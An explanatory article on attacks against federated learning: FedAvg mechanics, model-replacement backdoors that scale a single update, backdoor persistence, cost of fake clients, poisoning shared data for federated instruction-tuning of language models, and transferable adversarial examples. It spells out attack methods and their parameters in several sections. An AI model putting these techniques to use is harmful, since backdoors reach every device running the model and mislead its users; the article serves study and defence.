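# How one successful attack spreads to every device in federated learning, and why devices cannot be debugged one by one

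## What federated learning is and what every device receives

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Each owner, called a client, may be a personal device such as a phone or an organisation such as a hospital. Every client receives the same model, so an attack that gets into the model reaches all of them. Clients agree to take part because of privacy rules, but these rules also prevent engineers from inspecting any one client to find where the attack began.

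H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines the method largely by what leaves the client. The raw data stays on the client, which sends a central server only an update containing as little information as the learning task allows. The server combines this update with those from other clients as early as possible.

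### One round of training

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes these steps in detail, as carried out by Google's production system for Android phones. The system then served about 10 million active phones a day.

A phone is eligible for training when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, usually Wi-Fi. It then checks in with the server as ready to work on a particular learning problem, such as predicting the next word on a keyboard. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during the same window. The server picks a few hundred at random and tells the others when to try again.

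Each selected phone receives a plan and a checkpoint. The plan contains the computation to run, the criteria for choosing training examples and the number of passes to make over them. The checkpoint contains the current parameters of the global model, the shared model that the server maintains. The phone trains this model on examples that an app has stored locally, such as the suggestions it showed and whether the user accepted them. The phone then sends back its update, the difference between its final parameters and those it received.

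Between 6% and 10% of phones drop out of a typical round, so the server invites about 130% of the number it needs and closes the round once enough have reported. In one group of phones that Bonawitz and colleagues logged, 22% of training sessions finished their work but reported it too late to count. If too few phones report, the server abandons the round and leaves the global model unchanged. Otherwise it averages the updates, applies the result to the global model and starts another round. Google trained the next-word model for its Gboard keyboard, which has about 1.4 million parameters, in 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, over five days and across 1.5 million users.

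None of those phones used the half-trained model to suggest words. The copy a phone receives during a round is temporary. When training ends, engineers compare the new model with the old one in live tests. The server pushes the new model to phones only after these tests, for use in inference, which produces the predictions users see. Avent and colleagues describe this release as a staged rollout, much like the release of a model from an ordinary data centre.

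A few hundred or a few thousand clients receive a working copy of the model in each round, and everyone who uses the feature receives the finished model after training. The second group can be far larger than the first. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. Most of the rest never received any work. A phone can therefore run a compromised model without having taken part in any round of its training.

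### The averaging rule

The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write it as

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

Here $G^t$ is the global model at round $t$, meaning the full list of its parameters. The server has selected $m$ of the $n$ clients, and $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ holds after local training. The term in brackets is that client's update. The new model equals the old model plus $\eta/n$ times the sum of the updates.

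The server's learning rate, $\eta$, controls how far one round can move the model. If $\eta = n/m$, the factor in front of the sum becomes $1/m$ and the new model is the average of the local models. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 and three clients return 0.56, 0.47 and 0.53. Their updates are +0.06, −0.03 and +0.03, which sum to 0.06. The server adds a third of that, 0.02, so the parameter moves to 0.52. It does the same for every other parameter. A smaller $\eta$ would move the parameter less, and if $n$ is a hundred million and $\eta$ is small, a few hundred clients hardly move it.

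Google's production version takes a weighted average of the updates. Each phone multiplies its update by the amount of data it trained on, and the server divides the sum of these weighted updates by the total amount of data. Each phone reports its own amount.

The rule adds up all the updates it receives without testing whether they came from honest training. This weakness let Bagdasaryan and colleagues plant a backdoor using a single participant.

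### What the server does not see

An update can reveal a good deal about the examples it was computed from, so leaving the data on the phone does not by itself make it private. Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, give this as the reason Apple combines federated learning with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can make out one device's contribution in the result.

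Secure aggregation addresses the same leak with cryptography that reveals the sum of the updates to the server but no individual update. In the version Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the phones and the server exchange messages four times. In the first two exchanges, the phones establish shared secrets. In the third, each phone uploads its update under a mask, and the server adds the masked updates together. In the fourth, the phones reveal just enough of their secrets for the server to remove the masks from the total. The protocol still works if some phones drop out partway through.

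The computation the server must do for a secure sum grows with the square of the number of phones, which in 2019 limited each sum to hundreds of phones. Google therefore split larger rounds into groups, computed a secure sum for each group and added those sums in the ordinary way. The server then sees each group's total, and every group has at least some minimum size.

Secure aggregation protects a malicious client just as much as an honest one. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, a server that sees only sums can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to its sender. Not every system has this limitation, since secure aggregation was optional in Google's 2019 design. Even with the setting off, the server kept individual updates only in memory and wrote nothing to storage until it had combined them, so engineers had no record of single updates to examine.

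*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has since deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale. Phones must stay online through several exchanges, which has held back wider use. The paper's newer protocol needs only one message per phone, and Google is applying it to usage statistics for Android safety features rather than to training.

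Phones took part anonymously in Google's 2019 system, which did not tie them to user accounts. To keep impostors out, the system used attestation, in which Android checks that the device and the app are genuine before they may join. This blocks many compromised phones and fake clients, but it does not check the data. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give the example of a content farm that uses genuine phones to steer a model. Someone could type the same slogan ten thousand times on an unmodified phone, and the phone would still pass attestation.

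The server also collects little history on each phone. Avent and colleagues assume that a device will probably take part only once in training a given model. The Japanese keyboard run had 3,000 rounds with 6,500 places each, or 19.5 million places for 8.5 million phones. That is an average of a little over two turns per phone, which is still very little to judge a phone's behaviour by.

The last obstacle is that data differs from device to device. Many statistical methods assume that all samples come independently from one distribution (IID). Federated data is non-IID, since a nurse in Osaka and a teenager in Kyoto type different things, and two hospitals treat different patients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that local models therefore overfit, drift away from the global model and differ considerably from one another. Averaging evens out these differences well enough to give an accurate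 shared model, but because of them, an odd-looking update often just comes from an unusual user.

### Phones and institutions

Most of the above concerns cross-device federated learning, which involves very large numbers of personal devices. Cross-silo federated learning involves a few organisations that want a joint model but cannot pool their records for legal or commercial reasons. Avent and colleagues compare the two settings roughly as follows.

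| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients | Phones and other devices, up to 10 billion | Organisations or data centres, typically 2 to 100 |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | Each client has a name and the server can reach it |
| Availability | A fraction at any one time | Nearly all clients, nearly always |
| Participation | Probably once per model | Possibly every round |

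Problems are much harder to diagnose on phones than in hospitals. A coordinator who suspects one of twelve hospitals can call and ask someone there to investigate, but has no one to call about one of twelve million anonymous phones. The coordinator can't see the raw data in either setting.

### Three kinds of attack

Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the updates so that the trained model misbehaves. Untargeted poisoning makes the global model generally worse at its task. A backdoor makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger, and leaves its behaviour on other inputs unchanged. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has altered so that an already trained model misclassifies it, without any tampering with training.

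Bagdasaryan and colleagues illustrate the difference between adversarial examples and backdoors with an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. An attacker using adversarial examples would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor can use the unaltered advertisement as its trigger, so every car that runs the model makes the mistake without any change to the billboards.

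Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's output, and clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy about the same, so an accuracy test on ordinary inputs can miss it entirely. Untargeted poisoning is easier to notice because it makes the model perform worse.

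### Where it is in use

The largest documented deployment of federated learning is still on phone keyboards. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) states that every production Gboard language model trained on user data uses federated learning with differential privacy. These small models support features such as next-word prediction and slide-to-type, and Google says the keyboard has billions of users.

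Ji and colleagues at Apple describe federated training for the model that chooses which app should handle a virtual assistant request when the user doesn't name one, such as which music player to open. In a simulation of 500 rounds with 10,000 devices per round, the federated model chose correctly 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the same network trained conventionally. Apple's design sends updated models back to all users.

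Cross-silo use is patchier. Hospitals have an obvious motive because patient records are scattered across health systems that cannot easily centralise them, as *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) notes. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people who work on such projects and found that adoption remains limited, often because of contracts, trust and incentives rather than algorithms. Still, they list 11 of the 21 as at the production stage, including some in health care and finance. ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI* reported in September 2026 that the Canadian government was funding 14 projects with 55 partners to use federated health data.

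Google has made the most important recent change to the round described above. In the system that Daly and colleagues presented in 2026, phones no longer train anything. They encrypt their training data and upload it once, and the training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are sections of hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from reading their contents. Before uploading, a phone can check which programs will be allowed to process its data. The Japanese model used 17.8 million uploads, which arrived in about six days, and an English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor. Google counts this as federated learning because, since 2024, it has defined the term by privacy principles rather than by where the computation happens.

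Because phones now supply only data, an attacker can no longer use one to send the server an arbitrary change to the model's parameters, but can still use it to supply poisoned data. This is an inference from the design, since the paper's experiments concern privacy, device coverage and typing quality. The engineers who run the training still cannot read any one phone's contribution. Google has so far used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters.

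## How one participant's update ends up in every device's model

A single client normally has little influence on the global model because the server averages its update with dozens or hundreds of others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried the obvious attack, in which a client mixes backdoored examples into its own data, trains as usual and returns the result. This mostly failed because the honest updates diluted the backdoor and what was left of it soon faded from the global model. The attacker made slow progress even when the server selected it often. But the averaging rule doesn't limit the size of an update, so an attacker can undo the dilution by sending a larger one.

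### Scaling an update to survive the average

Their image experiment had $n = 100$ clients and $\eta = 1$, so each update had a weight of 1/100. Suppose one parameter of the global model is 0.50, and the attacker has privately trained a backdoored model in which it is 0.62. The attacker's true update is +0.12. The server adds a hundredth of this, 0.0012, and the parameter becomes 0.5012. If the attacker multiplies the update by 100 and sends +12, the server adds 0.12 and the parameter becomes 0.62. The same multiplication works for every other parameter, so the server installs the backdoored model as the new global model.

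In symbols, call the backdoored model $X$. The attacker sends the update $\frac{n}{\eta}(X - G^t)$, the server's factor $\eta/n$ cancels the attacker's factor, and the averaging rule gives

$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest } i}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The sum of the honest updates is small late in training, when they mostly reflect the quirks of individual clients and cancel one another out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack model replacement.

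A large population protects the model less than the formula might suggest. In their second experiment, the server selected only 100 of the 83,293 clients per round, so it needed a large $\eta$ for the model to learn much. They set $\eta$ to 800, which made the attacker's factor, $n/\eta$, about 104 instead of 83,293. More generally, if $\eta = n/m$, the factor is $m$, the number of clients in a round. An attacker who underestimates the factor still does well, since smaller factors also gave high attack success rates in their tests.

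A server with access to individual updates might detect one that is a hundred times too large. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can design the update to pass several plausible checks for abnormal updates.

### What a single attacker achieved

The image experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The server selected ten of the 100 clients in each round, and the clients held different mixtures of the categories. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars (30 pictures in CIFAR-10), cars with racing stripes (21), or cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). The attacker trained on all but three pictures of each kind, and the honest clients had no such pictures. To measure the attack success rate, the experimenters rotated and cropped the three remaining pictures into 1,000 test images.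 The rate therefore measures how reliably the backdoor works on variations of three photographs, and is weaker evidence of how it works on green cars in general.

In the word-prediction experiment, each client was one of 83,293 Reddit users, who averaged 247 posts each in November 2017. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a particular word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

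In the first set of runs, the server selected one attacker for one round only. The attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100% in both tasks, then declined gradually over the next 95 rounds. Accuracy on the main task did not change. Poisoned training data without the scaling planted no backdoor under the same conditions. A single update could also carry several backdoors. When the attacker trained on ten sentences together, the global model completed each one as the attacker intended at least 90% of the time, and its accuracy on the main task fell by less than one percentage point.

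An attacker with several clients gets more chances. In the image task, controlling 1% of clients achieved as much as controlling 20% with data poisoning alone. In the word task, 0.01% of the clients, or about eight people, were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. To match this, data poisoning would need 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, which is fifty times as many, but 2.5% of clients according to its results section, which would be about 2,080.

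The server fills 10,000 places over 100 rounds, so eight attackers among 83,293 participants would fill about one of them on average. The 50% figure therefore depends on roughly one successful update in each run, and on the backdoor lasting through much of the remaining rounds.

### Why accuracy stays flat and every device inherits the backdoor

The attacker tries to preserve the model's ordinary performance. Each batch of the attacker's training data mixes backdoored images with correctly labelled ones, so the model learns to treat the trigger as an exception. The attacker also starts from the current global model and trains at a low learning rate, which keeps the backdoored model close to the one it replaces. Large neural networks have enough spare capacity to learn the exception without losing much accuracy on other inputs. An engineer who measures accuracy on clean inputs therefore finds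 nothing wrong.

The backdoor is part of the global model's parameters, so every device that receives the model also receives the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to break into the other devices or know whose they are.

The attacker also does not have to be present when the backdoor is triggered, unless the trigger is a pixel pattern that someone must add to each image. If the trigger is the start of a sentence, any user who happens to type it gets the attacker's chosen word as a suggestion.

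In Google's 2019 system, a backdoor would have to survive until engineers picked a version to release. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, had in mind systems that keep training a model while people use it, where a backdoor can do harm even if it lasts only a round or two.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Honest clients keep training after the attack, and their updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. The speed depends largely on whether their data resembles the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that word-prediction backdoors faded sooner when the trigger was a common phrase, such as "like driving", or when the attacker's chosen word was unusual, such as "Jeep". Even a backdoor with both weaknesses stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Among the image backdoors, the striped wall outlasted the green cars. The researchers suspect that green cars are closer to pictures honest clients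 already have.

The paper gives a more specific explanation for the word model. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word in the dictionary, make up 94% of the model's parameters. A client changes only the embeddings of words that appear in its own data. If the trigger contains rare words, few clients change the parameters that hold the backdoor.

An attacker also does better late in training, closer to the model's release. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted after round 1,000 tended to last. Those from the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, because the model was still learning patterns common to all participants and its parameters were changing a lot.

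The more recent *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) broadly agrees about common and rare triggers. A few extra steps of training on a client's clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that responded to the meaning of a question. The paper contrasts this with the rare-word triggers of earlier attacks. The attacker was the server, but overwriting should work the same way whoever planted the backdoor.

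Attackers have also become better at making backdoors last. In an experiment in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for the first 400 rounds and then left. The success rate of the paper's new attack stayed high for more than 1,000 further rounds of honest training, while the success rates of two older attacks gradually declined. Backdoors can also persist without a central server. In *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), where clients exchange models directly, the success rate fell by only 30 percentage points in the 80 rounds after the attacker stopped.

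Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested persistence in a setting closer to a real institution's in *STAIN-FL*. They simulated four agencies that jointly train a model to detect incidents such as assaults and robberies in surveillance video, using 1,900 real recordings. One compromised agency labels its own low-light incidents as normal so that the shared model will miss incidents in the dark. It also concentrates its changes in parameters that the other agencies rarely update. All four agencies take part in all 1,000 rounds, and the attack starts at round 50.

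The compromised agency was harder to detect when it attacked only occasionally. Under FedAvg, occasional attacks lowered clean accuracy by 1.66% on average, less than the normal 2–3% fluctuation between rounds, and the backdoored model missed up to 56.7% of low-light incidents. Continuous attacks raised that peak to 77.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.51%, enough for an operator to notice.

Kaur and colleagues report that after occasional attacks ended, the backdoor's success rate exceeded 25% in 336 rounds on average. These rounds were not necessarily consecutive, and many of them probably reflect noise around the threshold, since the rate fluctuated by about six percentage points. The rate exceeded 50% in only two or three rounds after the attack and 40% in fewer than 20. Even an unattacked detector would presumably miss some incidents in the dark, so the attack doesn't account for the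 whole 25%. The strong effect faded within about 20 rounds, as one would expect with a trigger as common as poor light, but honest training took hundreds of rounds to remove a weaker one. In one configuration, the rate had still not settled below 20% after 919 rounds.

The compromised agency also had far more influence than a phone would, because it was one of only four clients and held 38% of the training videos.

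### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers have greatly exaggerated the danger of poisoning. Two of the four authors worked at Google. They object mainly to the numbers used in studies of untargeted poisoning, which typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, had all of them take part in every round and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones.

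They distinguish two kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data on a device, and the software computes the update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and can send any update, which model replacement requires. They consider it realistic for an attacker to control up to 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning.

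Their reasons for the lower figure are economic. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, rent access to a network of hijacked devices, or build one. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly, for instance by stealing bank logins. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably control the server too.

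These limits still allow for a lot of phones. On a service with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 devices.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then ran untargeted attacks against plain averaging. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies:

| Task | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
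| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. Data poisoning did little damage, but the conclusion is harder to accept for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy by nine or ten percentage points on two of the three tasks. Elsewhere they call a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because the results section gives drops of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning. Their case is stronger when the server limits the size of each update, which kept the drop to one point or less on all three tasks at realistic numbers of attackers.

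The protection comes from random selection. In the FEMNIST runs, the server filled 50 places in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 places in total. Attackers with 0.01% of the clients would get two or three of them. If an untargeted attacker ruins the model in one round, honest clients then repair it. The scoring also favours the defence, because it records the best accuracy the model reached in any round. If an attacker wrecked the model in round 300, its accuracy in round 299 would still count.

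This reasoning does not apply well to backdoors, because a backdoor may need only two or three turns. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one. Shejwalkar and colleagues state that they did not test backdoors or other targeted attacks. They also note that mislabelling training data can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, although it has no effect as an untargeted attack.

They also left out fake clients, assuming that production systems block them, and model poisoning among organisations, which they consider impractical because banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. STAIN-FL assumes the case they rule out, in which someone else controls an agency's training. Neither paper offers evidence of how often that happens.

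### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar critique to backdoors. They re-ran six published backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. The server selected ten of 100 clients at random each round, and the clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. The attacker controlled between 1% and 10% of clients and could not scale its updates. They averaged the attack success rate over the final tenth of training instead of measuring it only in the last round.

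Several of the attacks had looked almost uniformly strong under idealised conditions, but under realistic conditions the results depended heavily on the data. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. On two tabular datasets, most were weak or erratic, and model replacement remained largely ineffective on one of them. One attack reached a high success rate on shopping records, but accuracy on clean data collapsed at the same time, which would have revealed the attack.

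It isn't surprising that model replacement performed poorly, since Chen and colleagues removed the scaling that makes it work. They removed it because scaling noticeably reduced clean accuracy in their own tests, and they think a careful attacker would avoid it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found no such reduction, so scaling's effect on clean accuracy appears to vary with the task and the set-up.

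Chen and colleagues are more convincing on attacks that require regular participation. If the server selects 10% of clients at random each round, the chance that a particular client is selected in five specific consecutive rounds is 0.001%. Many published attacks assume this kind of regular participation, but an attack that uses a single well-timed update doesn't need it.

Their population is small, and even 1% is a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. But Shejwalkar and colleagues also surveyed nine industry platforms for federated learning and found that seven list no protection against poisoning and nearly all offer plain FedAvg.

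### Fake clients cost less than compromised ones

An attacker who can't afford to take over real devices may be able to create fake ones. *MPAF* (2022) introduced an untargeted attack that uses only fake clients, with no genuine data and no information beyond the global model that the server sends them. When fake clients made up 10% of the total, accuracy on the shopping records fell by 32%, even though the server discarded extreme values before averaging. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) argues that it is realistic to assume an attacker can create fake clients, because one laptop can imitate many phones with emulators, which are programs that run a phone's software on a computer.

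*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of using compromised and fake clients. It assumes that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1, and that one device in a hundred has the app that takes part in training. To get 100 compromised clients with real data, the attacker therefore has to rent 10,000 devices, which costs $10,000. Fake clients can run on any device, so 112 of them cost $112.

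The cheap attack is weaker, but less so than the price suggests. With 1,000 clients training on CIFAR-10 and a server that took the median of the updates instead of the mean, the $10,000 attack cut accuracy to 33.1% and the $112 attack cut it to 49.0%. Mozaffari and colleagues also tried a mixture, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients and uses their data to make the fake ones more harmful. Here are their results when malicious clients made up 20% of the total:

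| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Cost | Accuracy after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |

Random guessing would give 10%. An attacker with one real client therefore does nearly as much damage for $250 as an attacker who spends $20,000.

These prices are assumptions, and the system has only about a thousand clients. In a service with a billion genuine installations, an attacker would need 250 million fake ones to control 20% of the total, and on Google's system each fake would have to pass attestation. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that nobody could add fake clients on this scale to Google's keyboard or Apple's Siri. They worry more about smaller applications built on third-party software, and about networks of cameras and routers.

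Studies of untargeted attacks still usually assume that a large share of clients are malicious. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients and a server that selected 1% of them per round and used a defence that filters suspicious updates. The attack reduced accuracy by 22 points with 5% malicious clients and by 73 points with 20%. Those shares are unrealistic for a phone keyboard, but may be realistic for a small service that lets anyone register a device.

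There is therefore no single answer to how many devices an attacker must control. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a good case that wrecking the model of a very large, well-guarded service is expensive. But neither the cost study nor *XFED* tested backdoors, and nobody has shown that the low limits of 0.01% and 0.1% would keep a backdoor out of a model trained by plain averaging.

### Poisoned data in honest hands

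All of these estimates count malicious clients, but a backdoor can get into the model without any. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies organisations that jointly train a language model to follow instructions. These organisations often use data they did not write, including crowdsourced examples and logs of conversations with users. An outsider can plant poisoned examples in these sources, and honest organisations then unknowingly train on them.

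The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter language models and two trivia question sets, with ten clients and 100 rounds. One trigger was the ordinary word "Firstly" and the other was a set of meaningless letter pairs. When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%, depending on the model, questions and trigger. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious figure of over 85% with less than 10% of the data poisoned. With 2% poisoned, the rate was above 70%. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

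No scaling was necessary because the server averages the clients' updates, and here every update includes the same small push towards the backdoor. If ten clients each return an update that includes a push of +0.01, the average also includes +0.01, while the differences between clients cancel. An ordinary poisoned update gets averaged away because the other updates don't share its direction. Selecting clients at random doesn't help either, since whichever clients the server picks will carry the same push.

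The attack's success therefore depends heavily on how many clients have poisoned data. When only one client in ten had poisoned data, again at 10% of its examples, the success rate stayed below 1%. With four in ten, it exceeded 60%. Two defences designed to detect unusual updates kept the rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Beyond that point they failed, because poisoned updates were no longer unusual.

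This changes the attacker's task from taking over devices to getting examples into sources that many clients use. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the cost at no more than $100. Attestation doesn't prevent the attack, because every device and program is genuine. The experiments gave all ten clients similar data, though, which makes it easier for a shared change in their updates to build up. The threat also seems greater for companies that draw on the same public datasets than for phone keyboards, where an attacker would have to influence what millions of people type.

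Shejwalkar and colleagues had tried something similar in 2021, spreading a small share of poisoned users evenly across 50 simulated organisations. They found no effect, but they measured overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves unchanged.

A follow-up paper, *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), moved the defence to the clients, where the data is visible. Each client groups its training examples by how they would change the model, and the server combines summaries of these groups so that clients with few examples can benefit from the others. Clients then discard or repair suspicious examples before training starts. This caught between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to almost zero, compared with 91% to 99.8% without a defence. The method needs honest clients that can run the analysis on a large language model, which is reasonable to expect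 of a company but much harder on a phone.

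## How an input crafted on one device can fool the others

An attacker can also target the finished model instead of interfering with training. Anyone with a copy can search it for adversarial examples, and because every device runs the same model, an input that fools one copy fools the others too. Researchers call this an evasion attack. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) notes that people sometimes mistake it for data poisoning because both involve altered data.

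If a model stays in a data centre, an attacker can usually only send it queries or train a substitute. Federated learning sends the model to clients, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) warns that any malicious client might therefore have full access to it. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) describes a hypothetical participant who copies the model from a device's memory, uses the copy to design stickers that cause it to make errors, and puts them on road signs. Any car that runs the model may then misread those signs.

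The attacker still has to get each victim's device to process the altered input. This is easy with a road sign or a spam email, but hard with a phone keyboard, where the input is whatever the user types.

### When every copy is identical

In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured how well such attacks work between participants. They trained models with FedAvg across 40 simulated clients and had each client attack all the others. They also tested an outsider who crafted the examples on a separate model, trained from a different random starting point. The table gives the victims' accuracy.

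| Task | No attack | Attack by a participant | Attack by an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CelebA (faces) | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| Fake News (articles) | 61% | 0% | 25% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because the attacker and the victim have identical models. Clients that trained alone classified 33% of the CIFAR-10 attack images correctly, but only 38% of ordinary images, so they lost most of the accuracy that federated learning is supposed to provide.

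### When the copies differ slightly

Some federated systems leave each client with a slightly different model. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, study whether adversarial examples still transfer between such models. They use FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds a penalty when a client's model moves far from the global model during local training. The attacker is a current or former client who knows the task and has one local dataset and one local model, but controls no other client and has never seen the victims' models.

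They define transferability through the loss, a number that rises as a model gives less probability to the correct answer. Let $w_A$ and $w_V$ be the parameters of the attacker's and the victim's models, $x'$ the altered input and $y$ its correct label. The measure is the gap between the two losses:

$$\left|\,l(f(w_A; x'), y) - l(f(w_V; x'), y)\,\right|$$

The smaller the gap, the better the example transfers.

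Their theorem sets an upper limit on this gap. The proof first assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, so two models with similar parameters have similar losses. It then works out how far apart the two models can drift in a round. Both clients start from the same global model, and each step of local training can separate them further if their data contains different proportions of each class. The resulting limit is the difference in class proportions multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of local steps and the size of the changes. (The printed theorem adds these two quantities, but the proof multiplies them.)

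An upper limit on the gap between the two models' losses is informative only when it is small. Suppose a model sorts pictures into ten classes and an altered picture has a loss of 5 on the attacker's copy. If the theorem limits the gap to 1, the loss on the victim's model is at least 4. Under the usual loss function, the victim's model then gives the correct label a probability of at most 1.8%, so it must give another label a higher one. If the limit is 6, the victim's loss could be anything from 0 to 11, and the picture may or may not fool the model.

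A strong enough example is therefore guaranteed to transfer when the limit is small, but not when it is large. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better between clients with similar data. That may well be true, but the theorem does not show that a client with unusual data is any safer, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

The proof also does not cover every case in the threat model. It assumes that pictures of a given class look alike on both clients, which fails if one hospital's scanner produces darker images than another's. And it assumes that both clients start from the same global model, so it does not apply to a former client with an old copy.

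Xiong and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients and four published attacks. The attacks succeeded much less often as the difference between the two models' parameters increased. Larger differences in class proportions also tended to accompany larger loss gaps, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other.

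In practice, though, these differences did not protect the clients. Undefended models classified 76% to 98% of ordinary pictures correctly but fewer than 1% of the attack pictures, even when the clients' data differed considerably.

### When the attacker has no copy

Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, doubt that participants can easily access the model. Google's keyboard, for instance, trains inside an app, so an attacker would have to break into the app or decrypt its traffic. But participants have their own data, which helped train the model, so Li and colleagues consider clients who take part honestly and later use that data to train a substitute model.

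The study split CIFAR-10 equally among 100 clients. Its transfer rate is the share of altered pictures fooling the substitute model that also fool the federated model, counting only pictures that both models classified correctly before they were altered. A basic substitute trained on one client's data achieved a rate of about 3%, and a better-trained one achieved 36%. With three clients' data and a stronger attack, the rate exceeded 80%, although the paper's introduction gives 81% for five clients.

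Three clients held only 1,500 pictures between them. On a service with millions of phones, 3% of clients would be an enormous number, but the quality of a substitute presumably depends more on how much data the attacker has than on its share of the total. Li and colleagues did not test this at the scale of a phone service.

They also compared federated models with centrally trained ones, stopping the training of both at the same clean accuracy. These are the transfer rates for the larger of their two networks, ResNet50:

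| Dataset | Model used to craft the examples | Federated target | Central target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Federated | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Central | 71.9% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet200 (photographs) | Federated | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet200 (photographs) | Central | 54.0% | 83.1% |

Inputs crafted to fool a centrally trained model fooled a federated model less often than they fooled another centrally trained one. Li and colleagues attribute this to federated models learning from scattered, uneven data and averaging many updates. The inputs generally fooled the federated model less often as the researchers spread the data over more clients or averaged more updates per round.

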